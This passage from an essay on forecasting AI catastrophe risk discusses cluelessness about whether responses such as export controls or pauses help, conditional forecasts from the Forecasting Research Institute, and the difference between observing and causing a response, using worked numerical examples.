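Most responses to AI warnings are cases of complex cluelessness. With export controls, for example, evidence about the American lead does little to settle how much the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Someone who says the effects "could go either way, so they cancel" is treating complex cluelessness as if it were simple.

The result of giving each possibility an equal chance also depends on how the forecaster divides them up. Greaves gives the example of a book taken from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red seems to be a half, but it is much lower if each colour counts separately. In the odds example, equal chances of "helps" and "harms" give an average risk of 25.3%. Adding "does nothing" as a third equal possibility lowers the average to 23.5%. If the forecaster instead splits "harms" into "starts a race" and "makes companies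 secretive", and gives each the same chance as "helps", the average is 31.1%. None of these lists is neutral, so the forecaster needs evidence about the response itself.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, forecasters would have even less reason to assume that unknown effects cancel out.

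### One best estimate or a range

Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position should believe. On the orthodox view, which Greaves accepts may be right, a rational person assigns one probability to each possibility and acts on the expected value. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* defends this view, arguing that even someone with very wide bounds on a probability has an average estimate within them, and that this average differs between problems. People also have to act in the meantime, and a government that can't decide whether export controls help must still either have them or not.

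A forecaster can instead keep a range of estimates, without favoring any one over others that the evidence doesn't distinguish from it. Suppose the forecaster can say only that a response has between a 50% and an 80% chance of helping. In the odds example, with a baseline of 20%, this gives a risk of between 14.7% and 25.3%. The range extends both below and above the baseline, so the forecaster can't say whether the response reduces the risk.

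Greaves considers several rules for acting on such a range. A liberal rule permits any action unless an alternative is better on every estimate, so it would permit both encouraging the response and discouraging it. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it would forbid both. On a third view, there is no fact about whether either is permissible. None of these helps a minister who has to decide soon. But if better evidence narrowed the chance of helping to between 70% and 80%, every estimate would put the risk between 14.7% and 18.2%, and all three rules would favour encouraging the response.

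A single number has a different weakness, which is that it hides how much the risk depends on whether the response helps or harms. The midpoint of the original range is a 65% chance of helping, which gives a risk of exactly 20%, the same figure that someone who had never thought about the response would publish. But a forecaster who had considered the response would move to 7.7% on learning that it had helped, or to 42.9% on learning that it had harmed, so finding out would be very useful to them.

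It therefore seems best to publish a single estimate of the risk alongside the range for the chance that the main response helps. Readers can use the estimate to make decisions and score the forecast, and the range to see when it is unclear whether the response will help or harm.

### What forecasters do now

Most public estimates of AI risk are single numbers with no stated assumption about how people will respond. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that experts disagree partly because some have careful companies and strict governments in mind and others don't. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 30% if the response fails and 2% if it succeeds. If one expects success with 90% probability and the other with 20%, their forecasts will be 4.8% and 24.4%.

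There is some evidence that real forecasters differ in this way. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists four main sources of disagreement: how adequately society would respond, how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Different expectations about society's response are unlikely to explain so large a gap by themselves.

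*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at the same institute that did the sum with real forecasts. The project used four yes-or-no questions, with sixteen possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters estimated the chance of each combination and the risk of human extinction from AI if it occurred. The weighted total was 0.94%. Much of this came from unlikely futures. For example, the group put the chance of two of the questions both having their worst answers at only 2.8%, but the risk in that case at 6.2%, so this case accounts for nearly a fifth of the total.

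Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold since an earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues think events since then, or working through the scenarios, may have caused the increase.

One of the four questions was whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths by 2050, after which experts would judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. On average, a "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk by 23, although one person's strong opinion greatly affected this figure. The question combines a disaster with a failed response, so it can't show how much the response matters. A second question, about the same number of deaths followed by an effective response, would separate the two.

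The same researchers asked about an AI arms race. They defined it as either heavy spending by the American and Chinese governments, with little research collaboration and similar economic strength, or very high private investment with no dominant company. On average, learning that this had happened by 2030 would leave the superforecasters' estimates unchanged and multiply those of worried experts by only 1.1. The superforecasters gave such a race only a 39% chance, so their estimates did not already assume it. These results are some evidence against the view that warnings backfire mainly by encouraging a race. But only eight superforecasters and four experts answered, and the definition would include a competitive market in which nobody cut corners on safety.

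### What a conditional forecast can hide

A conditional forecast gives a probability that holds only if a stated event or response occurs. It doesn't necessarily show what that event causes. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters and worried experts how they would change their estimates of extinction risk if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. The experts would raise theirs by about half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

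Responses create the same difficulty, because governments are more likely to act when the danger looks serious. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a safety law would lower the risk in both cases.

| Alignment | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| easy | 20% | 5% | 4% |

If all we know is that the law has passed, alignment is probably hard, and the risk is 24.8%. If all we know is that it has not passed, alignment is probably easy, and the risk is 12%. The law therefore appears to double the risk, even though it lowers the risk whether alignment is hard or easy. Similarly, fires with more fire engines tend to do more damage because larger fires draw more engines.

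The sum over responses should use 24.8% and 12%, because these are the estimates the forecaster would hold after seeing what happened. The total is 18.4%. Someone deciding whether to support the law needs instead to compare the last two columns of the table. Forecasters should therefore say whether they mean "the risk if we learn that the law has passed" or "the risk if we make it pass".

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing after finding evidence that its AI is misaligned, and in the other it slows down. The two endings make the response explicit and easy to picture, but readers who want a forecast still need to know how likely each choice is, and how often the slower path would fail or the faster one succeed.

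Public forecasting sites could collect these numbers from many more people. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites anyone to estimate the chance that AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, and then again given different answers to four nearer-term questions. Nobody can usefully score the extinction forecasts for decades, but people can score the nearer-term ones sooner and so check at least part of each forecaster's reasoning.

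Publishing the parts of a forecast is useful even if nobody agrees with the total. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how one person can take the structure of another's forecast and put in different probabilities. A reader of the first table above might accept that a race would bring a 40% risk but put the chance of a race at 10% instead of 25%, and add the other 15 points to the chance of carrying on as before. That reader's total would be 18.5%. The two forecasters would then know that they disagree about what governments will do, and could look for evidence on that instead of arguing over AI in general.

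### Signs that a response is helping or harming

Forecasters should decide in advance what evidence they will watch for, because otherwise almost any event can seem to support what they already believe. Theory rarely persuaded the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Similarly, people who disagree about a response may still agree on what its success or failure would look like.

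| Response | Evidence that it helps | Evidence that it harms |
|---|---|---|
| a company pauses training | its rivals slow down too, and outsiders confirm the repairs | its rivals rush ahead, and it makes up the lost time in one large jump |
| a government tests AI models | a company delays a domestic model that failed | officials publicize only the faults of foreign models |
| the US and China hold talks | each reports accidents that embarrass its own companies | each hides its best models from the other |
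| donors pay for safety research | models improve on tests that don't simply track general ability | the money mostly makes models more capable |

A forecaster can use such evidence to update an estimate. Suppose a response has a 65% chance of helping, which leaves the risk at 20% in the odds example. The forecaster then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the response is harmful as if it is helpful. The chance that the response is helping falls to 38%, and the risk rises to 29.4%.

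Signs that point the same way should not always be counted as separate evidence. If a pause ends early and a rival launches a new model the same week, both may have the same cause. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that it doesn't know how closely the events in its questions depend on one another, so it can't say how people should update when several occur together.
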